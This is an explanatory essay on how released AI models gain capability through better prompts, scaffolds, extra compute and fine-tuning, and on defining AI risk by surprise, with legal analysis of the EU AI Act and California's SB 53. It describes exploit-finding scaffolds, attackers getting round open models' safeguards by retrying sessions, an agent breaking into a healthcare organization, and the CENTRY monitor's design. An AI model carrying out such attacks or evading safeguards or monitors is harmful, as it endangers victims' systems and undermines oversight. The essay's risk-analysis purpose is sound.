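# Defining AI risk by surprise when capabilities keep growing after release

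## What is capability elicitation, and why can a released model become more capable?

Capability elicitation means getting an artificial intelligence (AI) model to perform as well as it can on a task. Developers do this before release to learn whether the model could, for example, help someone break into a computer network. Users continue to do it after release, usually without thinking about safety, whenever they find a better way to phrase a request or connect the model to a new tool. A model's *capability* here means what someone can get it to do, which may be much more than it does by default when a person types a question into a chat window.

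Elicitation matters to the definition of AI risk because many definitions judge a model, or its developer, by what a careful person could have expected. If people keep finding ways to make a model do more after its release, expectations from release day go out of date, even though nobody has altered the model.

### How developers train, test and release a model

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces text, one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its output depends on its *weights*, the numbers that set the strength of each connection in its neural network. Developers arrive at these numbers by training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual sequence. In pre-training, the developer feeds the network an enormous body of text and other data, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands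 of specialized chips. The result is a base model. In post-training, the developer refines the base model with further examples and with rewards for good answers, typically alternating between this and testing until satisfied with the results.

The developer next combines the model with other software, such as a chat interface, web access and filters for harmful content, to make a *system*. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that uses the model GPT-5. A model can be released as closed or open-weight. Outsiders use a closed model by sending requests to the developer's computers, and they never see the weights. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, and the developer cannot take them back.

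After a model is released, its weights stay the same until somebody trains it again. Its performance can still improve, because its answers depend on more than the weights. A model with weights θ assigns a probability p(y | x; θ) to each text y that might follow a text x. Training changes θ. A user can change the answer without changing θ by adding instructions, a worked example or the output of another program to x. A user can also run the model fifty times and keep the best result, which changes neither x nor θ.

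### One task, from a bare prompt to fine-tuning

Tests on finding software flaws show how this works in practice. Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research team Project Zero, reran a set of tests that Meta had published earlier that year, but under different conditions. The models they tested are now long out of date. Some of the tests concerned buffer overflows, in which a program writes more data into a block of memory than the block can hold. The model had to supply an input that exploited the flaw.

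Meta's researchers had used only a *prompt*, the text that a user gives to a model. It contained the program's entire source file and asked for a single string in reply, with no reasoning allowed. GPT-4 Turbo, then one of OpenAI's best models, scored 0.05 out of 1, and the researchers concluded that language models still needed to improve. Glazunov and Brand thought this set-up was unrealistically hard, because a human researcher would make a guess, test it and use the result to make another.

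The easiest improvement is a better prompt. The prompt can include a few examples of flawed code with an explanation of each, which *LLMs in Code Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) contrasts with giving no examples. It can also state the aim. Meta's prompt never mentioned that the program contained a flaw to exploit. When Glazunov and Brand added a sentence saying so, the score of Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model, rose from 0.26 to 0.72. The model had tools and twenty attempts in both cases, so the sentence alone did not produce the higher score.

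Those tools came from a *scaffold*, also called a harness, which is software that gives a model tools, memory, instructions and repeated attempts. The Project Zero scaffold offered a code browser, a place to run short Python scripts, and a debugger, which shows what a program is doing as it runs. When the model requested a function's source code, the scaffold fetched it. The model then wrote a script to build an input, and the scaffold ran the program on that input and returned the outcome. At the end, a separate component checked whether the attack had worked. With this scaffold, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.71 in one attempt of at most sixteen steps. A scaffold can only draw on abilities the model already has, and the older GPT-3.5 Turbo rose only from 0.02 to 0.04. Glazunov and Brand observe that smaller models struggle to chain so many tool calls together reliably.

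Scaffolds still make a large difference to much newer models. *SWE-Test* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) sets models the related task of finding an input that drives a real program down a chosen path. Z.AI's GLM-5.1 solved 23.3% of the tasks in one general-purpose scaffold and 1.7% in another, with identical weights and the same feedback available. A person doesn't have to write the better scaffold. *MetaVul* (Ceka, Garg and colleagues, 2026) revises a simple scaffold in an automated loop, using pairs of flawed and repaired functions as feedback. Scaffolds developed with one model also helped other models.

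The third change is to let the model work for longer. A *token budget* is the amount of text a model may read and write while attempting a task, and it is a measure of the computing used to run the model. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) counts the model's input, output and intermediate reasoning. It points out that a low score may only mean that the budget ran out.

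Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, describe the spending of such a budget as two loops. In the inner loop the model acts, receives the result and acts again, for at most N rounds. In the outer loop the scaffold clears the memory and starts afresh, at most k times, stopping at the first success. If each fresh start succeeded independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of them works would be

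1 − (1 − p)^k

which for p = 0.1 and k = 20 comes to about 0.88. Real attempts are not independent, since a model that misunderstands a program once will often misunderstand it again, and the returns diminish. The outer loop also needs a reliable sign of success and a target that tolerates failure. A program on the attacker's own machine meets both conditions. A login page that locks the account after several wrong passwords does not, and there k may have to be 1.

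GPT-4 Turbo scored a perfect 1.00 on the buffer overflow tests when given ten attempts in the Project Zero scaffold. It had scored only 0.20 with twenty attempts using Meta's bare prompt, so repeated attempts helped far more once the model had tools to learn from its mistakes.

*Fine-tuning*, the last step, does change the model's weights. It means training a finished model further on a smaller, chosen set of data or tasks. Wei and colleagues did this with an open-weight model and no outside help. The model attempted a set of practice security puzzles, an automatic check identified the successful attempts, and the researchers trained the model on those. They wanted to see what an attacker could do with about eight hours on one high-end chip, a tiny fraction of the computation used in pre-training.

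Fine-tuning can change something as ordinary as a model's working habits. In *CyberForge* (2026), a study of small models on software security tasks, one model kept editing code without running anything to check the edits, and completed a cycle of editing and checking on only about a fifth of the tasks. Training on examples from a stronger model moved it toward completing the cycle. An evaluator who tested the model before this training would have recorded a failure, even though the training changed its habits more than its knowledge.

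### Inference, systems and asset gain

*Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, uses "non-model gains" as a general term for improvements that do not come from pre-training or standard post-training, and distinguishes three kinds.

*Inference gain* comes from using more computing power during inference, which means running a trained model. Within limits, extra computing can substitute for a bigger or better model. Goemans and colleagues cite DeepSeek-V3.2, an open-weight model that beat the generally superior Gemini 3 on several well-known benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. Earlier models gained little from extra computing, but reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching correct answers, made later ones better able to use it.

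*Systems gain* comes from what people build around a model or do to it for a particular purpose, including elaborate prompts, tools, scaffolds and teams of several models. Goemans and colleagues also include fine-tuning for a narrow use. Their main example is Big Sleep, a successor to the Project Zero scaffold and the first system of its kind to discover a flaw that the software's makers did not know about. Once someone works out a good scaffold, its design spreads freely, even if the model's weights remain secret.

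*Asset gain* comes from combining a model with something that its developers and testers did not have, such as classified data, specialized hardware or a government's expertise in weapons. Few actors have these assets, and a developer without them has very little basis for estimating what the model could do with them.

Applied to the search for software flaws, the distinctions look like this:

| What someone adds | What happens to the weights | Kind of gain |
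|---|---|---|
| Clearer instructions or worked examples | Nothing | Systems |
| A scaffold with a debugger | Nothing | Systems |
| More tokens or more attempts | Nothing | Inference |
| Fine-tuning on security puzzles | They change in one user's copy | Systems |
| A secret list of undisclosed flaws | Nothing | Asset |
| The developer's own retraining | They change for every user of the new version | None of the three |

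In practice, these kinds occur together. For example, an agent that looks for flaws in code needs a scaffold to examine code at all, and a large budget to examine a lot of it.

The underlying model may still limit what a scaffold can achieve. Goemans and colleagues concede that many of the best-known demonstrations, including Big Sleep, used models at or near the frontier. But they argue that as widely available models improve, more people can reach a dangerous result with a scaffold, even if the best results still require the best model. Better models can also make a scaffold unnecessary. Shi and colleagues cite an Anthropic report that its current models find serious, previously unknown flaws in well-tested software without any specialized harness.

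Some of what a scaffold achieves may not be attributable to the model inside it. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), stronger models wrote scaffolds for a weaker one, GPT-5.4-mini, and every scaffold raised its scores. The paper concludes that scaffolding "reallocates" raw reasoning capability rather than replacing it, because the stronger model does part of the thinking in advance and saves it as code. Wei and colleagues ruled out external help in their experiments for a similar reason, since it would have made it harder to tell how much of the risk came from the model. The broad definition of capability is still the useful one for safety, because the harm to a victim is the same whichever component found the flaw, but the division may matter a great deal when assigning blame.

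The developer's own update, the last row of the table, is a different sort of event. Developers often go on training a model after release and offer the new version under the same product name. Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, treat this separately from the case in which users discover new prompting strategies. A developer knows when an update is coming and can test it before launch, and a large enough change can go through the whole process of assessment again. No such moment exists for a prompt that a stranger discovers on a Tuesday evening and posts online. (Some updates only connect the model to new tools. Those leave the weights alone and are really systems gains that happen to come from the developer.)

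If a model's weights changed continuously as people used it, it would be harder to distinguish eliciting existing capabilities from adding new ones, but today's models are largely static. Training a model on new tasks tends to worsen its performance on old ones.

### Where the worry came from

In the best-known early example of a gain after release, *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima et al., 2022), researchers added "Let's think step by step" after each question they put to an existing OpenAI model. The phrase led the model to write out a line of reasoning, which the researchers then fed back to it with a second phrase, such as "Therefore, the answer is", to extract a final answer. Without any retraining, accuracy on MultiArith, a test of multi-step arithmetic problems, rose from 17.7% to 78.7%. PaLM, a large Google model, showed gains of similar size.

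The phrase helped where a problem needed intermediate steps that the model would otherwise have skipped. It hardly changed accuracy on two easier arithmetic tests and did not consistently help on commonsense questions. Developers have since built the lesson into training, so current reasoning models work through a problem at length without users having to prompt them to do so.

In 2023, two overlapping groups of researchers turned findings like this into a policy concern. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) gave the name "Unexpected Capabilities Problem" to the way dangerous capabilities can appear without warning and go unnoticed, both during development and after deployment. The paper listed techniques that can unlock new capabilities in a deployed model, including fine-tuning, prompting it to reason step by step, giving it external tools, using a model to search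 for better prompts, and using software that builds models into larger programs. It compared the model to a carpenter, whose abilities depend partly on the tools available to her. A model's assessed risk might therefore change after its release.

Shevlane and colleagues used the term *capability overhang* for abilities a model has that the research community has not yet noticed. Their example was GPT-3, which had existed for many months before researchers showed how much step-by-step prompting improved it. Anderljung and colleagues described a broader problem that also included abilities that emerge suddenly in training. Both groups recognized that a test before release could miss abilities a model already has.

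Neither paper had to settle what a tester should have expected. A definition of risk based on expectation does, and it must first specify which version of the model the expectation is about. It could be the chat product that ordinary customers used on release day, the same weights in the best scaffold anyone had built by then, those weights in a scaffold written a year later, or a fine-tuned copy on a stranger's computer. All of these go by the same model name, but they can differ greatly in what they can do.

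## What does it mean to define risk by surprise?

Anyone who defines risk by expectations must decide which version of a model those expectations concern and what follows when a model exceeds them. People give two opposing answers to the second question.

Suppose a developer releases a model in January, after its testers have tried and failed to make the model break into a company's network. In June, an outsider writes a scaffold that lets the same model succeed. One view is that a model is risky to the extent that it exceeds people's expectations, so the June break-in shows that this model is dangerous. The other is that only foreseeable harm counts, so the developer is excused because it could not have known this would happen.

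People prepare for what they expect, so an attack that nobody expected will often do more damage than the same attack with a year's warning. That is a reason to define risk by surprise. It also seems unfair to blame a developer for something that no careful person could have predicted. But if we accept both views, a company could avoid all responsibility for its model. It could argue that the model's expected abilities carry no risk, because they surprised nobody, and that its unexpected abilities carry no blame, because nobody foresaw them.

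### Probability, severity and fixed limits

The more usual definition of risk leaves surprise out. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, define risk as the combination of the likelihood and severity of harm. Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, write a version of this as a formula:

R = Σ L(ω) p(ω)

Here ω is a possible outcome, L(ω) is the harm it would do and p(ω) is its probability. A 1% chance of an attack costing £10 million adds £100,000 to R.

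R is also, confusingly, called *expected* harm. "Expected" here means averaged over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, and the more harm people expect, the higher the risk. Measuring risk by surprise reverses this relationship. If the chance of the £10 million attack rises from 1% to 50%, its contribution to R becomes fifty times larger, but the attack becomes much less surprising.

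A *risk threshold* is a limit on how much estimated risk is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues give examples from older industries. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. For a British nuclear plant, a risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 per year is unacceptable. A threshold for AI might limit how many percentage points a system may add to the likelihood of cybercriminals causing a certain amount of economic damage.

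These limits do not change with people's expectations. An aircraft that fails too often is over the limit even if every engineer predicted the failures. Expectations do affect the estimate that someone compares with the limit, and Koessler and colleagues consider current estimates of AI risk highly unreliable. They also warn that a threshold may give companies an incentive to produce artificially low estimates. They therefore recommend that companies use risk thresholds mainly to help set *capability thresholds*, levels of capability beyond which a system is too dangerous without further safeguards, and base most decisions on those.

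A third kind of limit is on the computation used to train the model, such as the 10²⁵ arithmetic operations in the EU's AI Act. Developers can measure this early and easily, and Koessler and colleagues see it as a first filter. But training computation stays the same when a model gains capabilities from a new scaffold after release, so this kind of limit can't detect the gain. A capability threshold can detect it if someone retests the model with the scaffold.

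### How to measure surprise

ISO 31000, the international standard for risk management, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, and an effect as a deviation, good or bad, from what is expected. Koessler and colleagues leave benefits out of their definition of risk and consider them only when deciding how much risk is acceptable.

The simplest measure of surprise is therefore the difference between a result and its forecast. Another is whether the result exceeds a high *quantile* of the forecast, such as the 95th percentile, the value that the forecaster thinks the result has only a 5% chance of exceeding. Information theorists use a third measure, the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened:

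surprise = −log₂ p

With base-2 logarithms, the unit of surprise is the bit. An event with probability one half has one bit of surprise, and an event with probability 1 in 1,024 has ten.

These measures can give different results. For example, a forecaster might predict how many of 100 hacking tasks people will be able to complete with a model a year after its release. If the forecast is a bell curve with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, its 95th percentile is about 66.

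| Tasks completed | Difference from the mean | Above the 95th percentile? | −log₂ p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | −20 | No | 7.5 bits |
| 50 | 0 | No | 4.6 bits |
| 70 | +20 | Yes | 7.5 bits |

Under the logarithmic measure, a disappointing model is as surprising as an alarming one. Even the most likely result has 4.6 bits of surprise, because there are many possible scores. The percentile picks out only the high results, which are the ones that matter for safety, but it doesn't show how far above the line a result lies. None of the measures takes account of what the 100 tasks are, so their values would be the same if the tasks were crossword puzzles.

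All of them also depend on how confident the forecaster was. With a standard deviation of 20 instead of 10, the 95th percentile rises to about 83, and a result of 70 is no longer a surprise by that test. A developer who wanted never to be surprised could make vague forecasts. (Checking forecasts against results over time is the usual remedy.)

Whether an event is surprising also depends on who is forecasting. In his work on "black swan" events, the Norwegian risk researcher Terje Aven treats surprise as relative to somebody's knowledge and beliefs. He distinguishes events that nobody knew were possible, events that some people knew about but the risk assessors did not, and events that the assessors knew about but dismissed as too improbable to matter. A scaffold that circulates on a hacking forum for months before the developer hears of it would surprise the developer but not the people on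 the forum.

### Surprise as a diagnostic in CENTRY

Banerjee and Raju use surprise in a design for monitoring AI systems after deployment, and their design shows why they keep it apart from risk. CENTRY observes a system from the outside, without access to its weights. Before each interaction, it computes a probability distribution for what the system will receive and do next. After the interaction, it computes

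Ŝₜ = −log p(yₜ | everything observed before t)

where yₜ is what actually happened. A high value means that the prediction was poor and that the interaction deserves a closer look.

Banerjee and Raju write that surprise is "not itself a risk label", because an unexpected interaction may be harmless and a harmful one may be statistically ordinary. In a separate step after every interaction, surprising or not, CENTRY rates the risk from the system's data, hardware and model, each on a scale from 0 to 1. These ratings determine whether CENTRY intervenes, for example by reducing the system's computing power or replacing the model with a safer one.

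The separation matters because CENTRY updates its predictions after each interaction, so repeated behavior becomes less surprising. If a system leaked customer records every afternoon, the first leak might be very surprising and the fiftieth hardly at all, though both would do the same harm. Banerjee and Raju design the risk estimates to change slowly and accumulate evidence, so that a problem doesn't disappear from them just because it has become familiar.

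A high average surprise doesn't necessarily mean that the forecaster is ignorant, either. The average is the sum of two quantities:

average surprise = H(p_true) + D(p_true ‖ p_forecast)

The entropy, H, measures how random the system itself is. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, D, measures how far the forecast is from the true probabilities. A perfect forecaster of a fair coin has D = 0 but still gets one bit of surprise at every toss. A mistaken picture of the system shows up in D, which CENTRY can't compute during operation because nobody knows the true probabilities.

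Surprise has some influence on CENTRY's interventions, because CENTRY adjusts its policy for intervening to minimize a weighted sum of expected future surprise, risk above the permitted limits and a penalty for intervening. If the weight on surprise is above zero, the policy favors the more predictable of two equally risky systems. This is sensible for a monitor because a predictable system is easier to control. Banerjee and Raju add separate constraints on the probability of exceeding each risk limit, to keep CENTRY from allowing a system that is predictably dangerous. Their safety guarantee holds only if the estimates of those probabilities are accurate enough.

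### A harmless surprise: the historical ciphers

A clear example of a harmless surprise came in autumn 2026. Carter Church, an engineer at the security company SentinelOne, used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to read a coded letter sent to one of Napoleon's generals in 1809. The letter had gone unsolved for more than 200 years, and the model broke the cipher in six hours, according to The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’* (2026), an AFP story. Church needed to learn "very little" about code-breaking or the period. The News International's *AI decodes Napoleon's cipher after 217 years in 6 hours* (2026) reports that he gave the model a single blurry scan from a 1969 French Army journal, and that the model both transcribed the marks and broke the code. Those tasks normally call for different specialists.

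Many other solutions appeared at about the same time. Satoshi Tomokiyo, a Japanese patent engineer who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, told AFP in October that people had used AI to crack most of the list since mid-September. Earlier in the year, a post on his blog, Cryptiana (2026), had noted that AI failed at a simple cipher task. A forecaster who consulted him that summer would probably have thought it unlikely that most of the list would be solved within a month. One code-breaker told Tomokiyo, "I feel useless," but the harm was otherwise close to zero, since the letter to Napoleon's general described troop positions in a war that ended two centuries ago.

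The timing suggests that this resulted from new models rather than from people putting models to a new use. In *AI labs need to start funding historical research*, Breen (2026) described decoding seventeenth-century letters with GPT-6 Sol and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 in the week of their release. Breen, a historian, expected such models to produce numerous advances if historians worked with them, and added that this had not been the case "as recently as last year". Researchers had been giving earlier models easier problems. *Solving Historical Ciphers with AI* is a case study of GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o on encrypted postcards, most of which used simple substitution ciphers, in which each letter or symbol stands for another.

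Church gives more weight to the new use. He told AFP that historians have more important problems to solve, so ciphers like his "often sit unattended", and that "what AI mostly brings is persistence". The letter had been in an online archive, and perhaps an older model could have read it if anyone had spent the hours on it. One reported solution came before the September wave. Jaff (2026), *Claude Fable 5.1 Solves the Cyphral Distich*, described how the evaluation company Vals AI gave that model a 370-year-old cipher and had an answer within a day. The security expert Bruce Schneier thought the result fitted AI's strength at problems that involve a lot of searching and testing. However, a reader's comment under Schneier (2026), *Claude Fable Solves a Historical Cipher*, linked to a purported refutation, so the case is weak evidence for either explanation.

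Giving the models of early 2026 the same scans, tools and number of hours would help settle the question. If they solved the ciphers, the capability was already there and nobody had elicited it. Until someone runs this test, the best guess is that better models account for most of the solutions, and that so many solvable ciphers had remained unsolved because people neglected them.

The answer matters to anyone who defines risk by surprise. If only the new models could do it, nobody's expectations of the older ones were wrong. If the older models could do it too, people had underestimated them since their release, and this came to light only because someone got curious one evening.

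### Harm without novelty: the autumn cyberattacks

In the same months, AI contributed to real harm in a way that specialists had long predicted. *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), published on November 24 by the British government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers were using what the NCSC calls agentic offensive frameworks, scaffolds originally written for red teaming, the practice of attacking an organization with its permission to find its weak points. These frameworks let a model search for flaws in everything a target exposes to the internet and try to exploit them in quick succession. The attacks caused harm ranging from outages to the compromise of whole systems, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026).

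Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike told a conference that attackers were getting good results from older open models such as DeepSeek's, whose safeguards are easy to overcome. If the model refused or failed, they could try again in a new session, which is the outer loop of repeated attempts described earlier. In one attack on a healthcare organization in Argentina, the attacker chose the target and asked the agent to find a way in, without telling it how. Within 90 minutes the agent had found and exploited an SQL injection flaw, a well-known weakness that lets an attacker send commands to a database through an ordinary input field.

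Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, quotes the NCSC's statement that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel". The NCSC had already forecast in January 2024 that AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks over the next two years. In *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025, the agency judged it highly likely that AI would increase intrusions by improving existing techniques rather than by creating new ones, and it expected most attackers to repurpose commercial and open-source models.

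If "highly likely" means a probability of 0.85, that forecast coming true carried −log₂ 0.85, or about 0.23 bits of surprise, less than a quarter of the surprise of a coin landing heads. Only the timing was hard to predict. On September 22, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that an NCSC official expected such attacks to grow, but that nobody had yet seen a rise comparable to the record number of security patches that summer.

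A definition based on surprise would therefore rank the ciphers as the more serious event. The attacks also weaken one argument for including surprise in the definition, which is that people prepare for what they expect. The NCSC had warned of such attacks for almost three years and says that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it has seen, but its warnings did not ensure that other organisations patched their servers. Where surprise does make an attack more damaging, an analyst can raise the figure for severity, L(ω), without needing a separate definition of risk.

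### Which model, whose resources and what date?

Both cases involved an expectation about "AI" or "the model", and neither expectation is definite enough to test. It helps to write the capability at issue as a function:

C(m, r, t)

Capability here means what an actor with resources r can get from model m at date t. Resources include computing power, skill, data and any scaffolds the actor can obtain. "More than expected" has no meaning until someone specifies the model, the resources and the date.

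Holding the model constant is harder than it looks, because one product name can cover several sets of weights. In spring 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, received an updated build of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and found it better at hacking. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports the institute's comment that "notable capability jumps do not always require new model releases". In the notation used here, the institute observed a change in m, although from the outside it looked like a gain in an existing model.

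The actor's resources help explain an apparent contradiction in the NCSC's statements. On November 24 it wrote that the attackers' tools "provide no new capability the typical threat actor would have access to". One week later it published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that the NCSC was responding to two models having solved the hardest hacking test that AISI had built. The statements can both be true because they are about different values of m and r. The first concerned ordinary criminals with cheap open models and free software, while the second concerned a government institute with frontier models.

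Even the November post described the frameworks as giving "an uplift in capability", which seems to contradict its own remark. The two statements are consistent if they measure capability differently. The frameworks added little to the set of weaknesses that an attacker can exploit at all, but they made a large difference to how many targets an attacker can search in a day, and at what price. Anyone who sets an expectation about capability therefore also has to choose how to measure it.

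Finally, there are two dates. One is the date t at which someone uses the model. The other is the *reference date* s, on which someone fixed the expectation. The expectation can be written as

Eₛ[C(m, r, t)]

meaning what a person at date s expects an actor with resources r to get from model m at date t. The developer in the opening example knew in January that its testers could not break into the network. That is an observation of C with t in January and r equal to the testers' own resources. It is not yet an expectation about June, when t is later and strangers have resources that the testers lacked. Treating the one as the other amounts to assuming that nobody will find a better way to use the model.

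### The dilemma of moving and fixed expectations

With this notation it is possible to state the central difficulty exactly. It rests on four premises.

1. After release, people tend to get more from the same model, so C(m, r, t) rises with t.
2. Developers know this at the time of release, at least in outline.
3. The harm that people do with a model depends on what they can do with it, and hardly at all on whether anyone predicted it.
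4. An expectation that serves as a yardstick either allows for foreseeable gains or stays at the level that testers measured at release.

In the example of the 100 hacking tasks, testers complete 20 with the model on release day. The developer's forecasters study earlier models and predict that people will be able to complete 50 within a year. A year later, people can complete 55.

Compared with the forecast, the excess is 5 tasks, well within the forecasters' range. Compared with the release-day result, it is 35. In both cases attackers can complete the same 55 tasks, and their victims suffer the same losses. The choice of yardstick alone determines whether the model was a surprise, and the consequences depend on what surprise is supposed to mean:

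| | Expectations allow for foreseeable gains | Expectations stay at release level |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise counts as risk | A dangerous model scores low because forecasters saw it coming | Every ordinary improvement raises the score, however harmless |
| Surprise excuses the developer | The developer answers for almost every later gain | The developer answers for almost none |

In the left column, good forecasting makes a model look safe without making it any safer. A forecaster could remove the remaining excess by predicting 55 tasks instead of 50. In the right column, a model becomes "riskier" every month as people use it to build a better tax adviser. If surprise also excuses the developer, the developer gains by testing badly, because it can later describe whatever its testers missed as unforeseeable.

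One could challenge premise 3 because warnings sometimes lead people to prepare. But in those cases the preparation reduces the harm, not the warning, and the autumn attacks showed that people don't automatically prepare when they have a forecast.

Premise 4 leaves out a compromise. On release day, the developer could publish a forecast for each later month and never revise it. The reference date s would stay fixed while t moved on. This is a better way to judge the forecasters than either yardstick in the table, since they get credit for the gains they predicted and can't rewrite their predictions afterwards. It still doesn't measure danger, because if the developer forecasts a catastrophe in month ten and it happens then, the surprise is small.

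### Does the word "reasonable" help?

Defenders of expectation-based standards can reply with a *reasonable-expectation standard*, which is based on what a careful person in the developer's position should have expected, not on what the developer did expect. If a company tested its model only with a bare prompt and was then astonished by what the model could do with a scaffold, it would have no excuse, because a careful tester would have tried a scaffold. The standard removes the reward for testing badly. Also, an unusually gloomy or vague forecast would no longer keep a result from counting as a surprise.

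What a careful person should expect still depends on the evidence available at the reference date, and that evidence grows over time. In 2021 a careful developer might well have failed to predict how much "Let's think step by step" would help a model with arithmetic. By 2026 no developer could plausibly claim to be unaware of prompts and scaffolds in general. Each gain that researchers publish makes the next one easier to foresee, so reasonable expectations move toward the left-hand column of the table.

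A standard based on what careful people expect may be what people want for assigning blame, since duties should grow with knowledge. But it is still flawed as a measure of risk, because a danger doesn't go away when careful people learn to expect it.

The size of a surprise also depends on how broadly we describe the event. The NCSC warned in its May 2025 forecast that "technical surprise is likely". A person can be fairly sure that something unforeseen will happen without being able to name it. Suppose that the probability of some new attack technique appearing within two years is 0.7, and the probability of one particular technique appearing in one particular month is 0.001. When that technique appears, the surprise is about half a bit under the broad description and ten bits under the narrow one. A victim's lawyer will prefer the broad description, and the developer's lawyer will prefer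 the narrow one. Judges in negligence cases have long faced this problem, and the word "reasonable" doesn't solve it.

The attack in Argentina could lead to such an argument. In the same forecast, the NCSC called fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks unlikely before 2027 and expected skilled people to remain involved. In Argentina, an agent broke into a healthcare organization in an hour and a half with almost no guidance, which sounds like what the NCSC had thought unlikely. But a person had picked the target, the agent had been asked only for a way in, and SQL injection is a very old technique. Whether the attack contradicted the forecast depends on how strictly one reads "end-to-end" and "advanced".

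## Which laws and company policies depend on what could be expected?

The main rules on advanced AI in the European Union, California and New York all contain the word "foreseeable". The rest of their wording differs, and the differences determine whether a developer has to consider scaffolds that other people write after the model's release. To apply such a rule, you need to know whose expectation counts, on what date, and for which configuration of the model. Most of the rules leave at least one of these unspecified.

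### Systemic risk in the EU's AI Act

The AI Act refers to foreseeable effects in its definition of *systemic risk*, which is the concern of the extra duties it places on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. According to point 65 on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, a systemic risk is specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, can spread at scale, and has a significant impact on the EU market. That impact can come from the models' reach or from "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on public health, security, fundamental rights and similar interests. The Act's general definition of risk is the usual combination of probability and severity, and doesn't mention expectations.

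Because the definition includes the word "actual", an effect that nobody could have predicted still counts once it has happened. A developer therefore can't exclude a harm by showing that it was a surprise. The definition also covers foreseeable harms that haven't happened yet.

The definition doesn't specify who must be able to foresee the effects, or when. "Reasonably" suggests a careful person with the available evidence, but that could mean the evidence available on release day or two years later, when a regulator opens an investigation. According to *Recital 110*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, systemic risks can arise throughout a model's life and depend partly on its access to tools. That supports taking into account scaffolds that people write after release.

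The comparison with other models could have the opposite effect. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities "recorded in the most advanced" models, and that standard rises every few months. Suppose the model in the earlier example, which completed 20 hacking tasks on release day and 55 a year later, was the best in the world at release. If the best new model can now complete 80, then on a literal reading the older one no longer has high-impact capabilities, even though it has become much more dangerous.

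Elsewhere in Article 3, surprise does trigger a duty. High-risk AI systems, such as some medical products, must pass an assessment before sale. A later change is a "substantial modification" only if the provider did not foresee or plan it in that first assessment. The Act therefore specifies whose expectation counts (the provider's) and when (at the first assessment). Planned changes are presumably exempt because the provider has already assessed them. This definition covers AI systems but not the general-purpose models inside them.

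The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*. The wording of Article 3 discussed here predates the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a July 2026 regulation that amended the Act to simplify its implementation.

### "Foreseeable and material" in California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. AGORA's copy of the law, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as "a foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work with such a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion of property. In that incident, the model must also have given expert-level help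 with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control.

There is no "actual or" in this definition. A risk that nobody could have foreseen isn't a catastrophic risk under SB 53, however many people it kills. This creates a puzzle about reporting. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovering them, and one kind of incident is harm from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk". After a disaster, a developer could argue that the risk was unforeseeable, that it was therefore never a catastrophic risk, and that it had nothing to report under this heading. (Other headings cover some cases, including deaths caused by a loss of control.)

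A court would probably reject this argument, though the law's wording leaves room for it. The legislature explained in the opening findings that it wanted reports so that the government could respond "in the event that advanced capabilities emerge". Almost any disaster is also foreseeable if it is described broadly enough.

The definition again doesn't specify a person or a date. Another part of SB 53 is clearer about the date. It prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts a statement made in good faith if it "was reasonable under the circumstances", so the date that matters is when the statement was made. If a developer honestly announces in January that its model can't break into a company network, and an outsider uses the model to do so in June, the January announcement doesn't become unlawful, but repeating it in July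 would be hard to defend.

SB 53 covers configurations fairly broadly. It defines deploying a model as making it available for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software", so the risks of deployment include what other people build with it. The law excludes harm from a model combined with other software only if the model "did not materially contribute" to the harm. If the other software were a debugger and a few scripts, the developer could seldom use that exclusion. The case would be harder to decide if a stronger model had written the scaffold and worked out part of the solution in advance.

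The duty to reassess a model after release is much narrower. A developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new model or a "substantially modified version" of an old one, and a large developer (with annual revenue above $500 million) must include a summary of its risk assessments. Large developers decide for themselves, in a published safety framework, when a modification is substantial. Scaffolding built by an outsider doesn't modify the developer's version, so it doesn't trigger a new report. Large developers must also review their frameworks every year, but SB 53 doesn't expressly require them to retest an unchanged model. However, they must comply with their own frameworks, so a large developer that has promised in its framework to retest its models is legally bound to do so.

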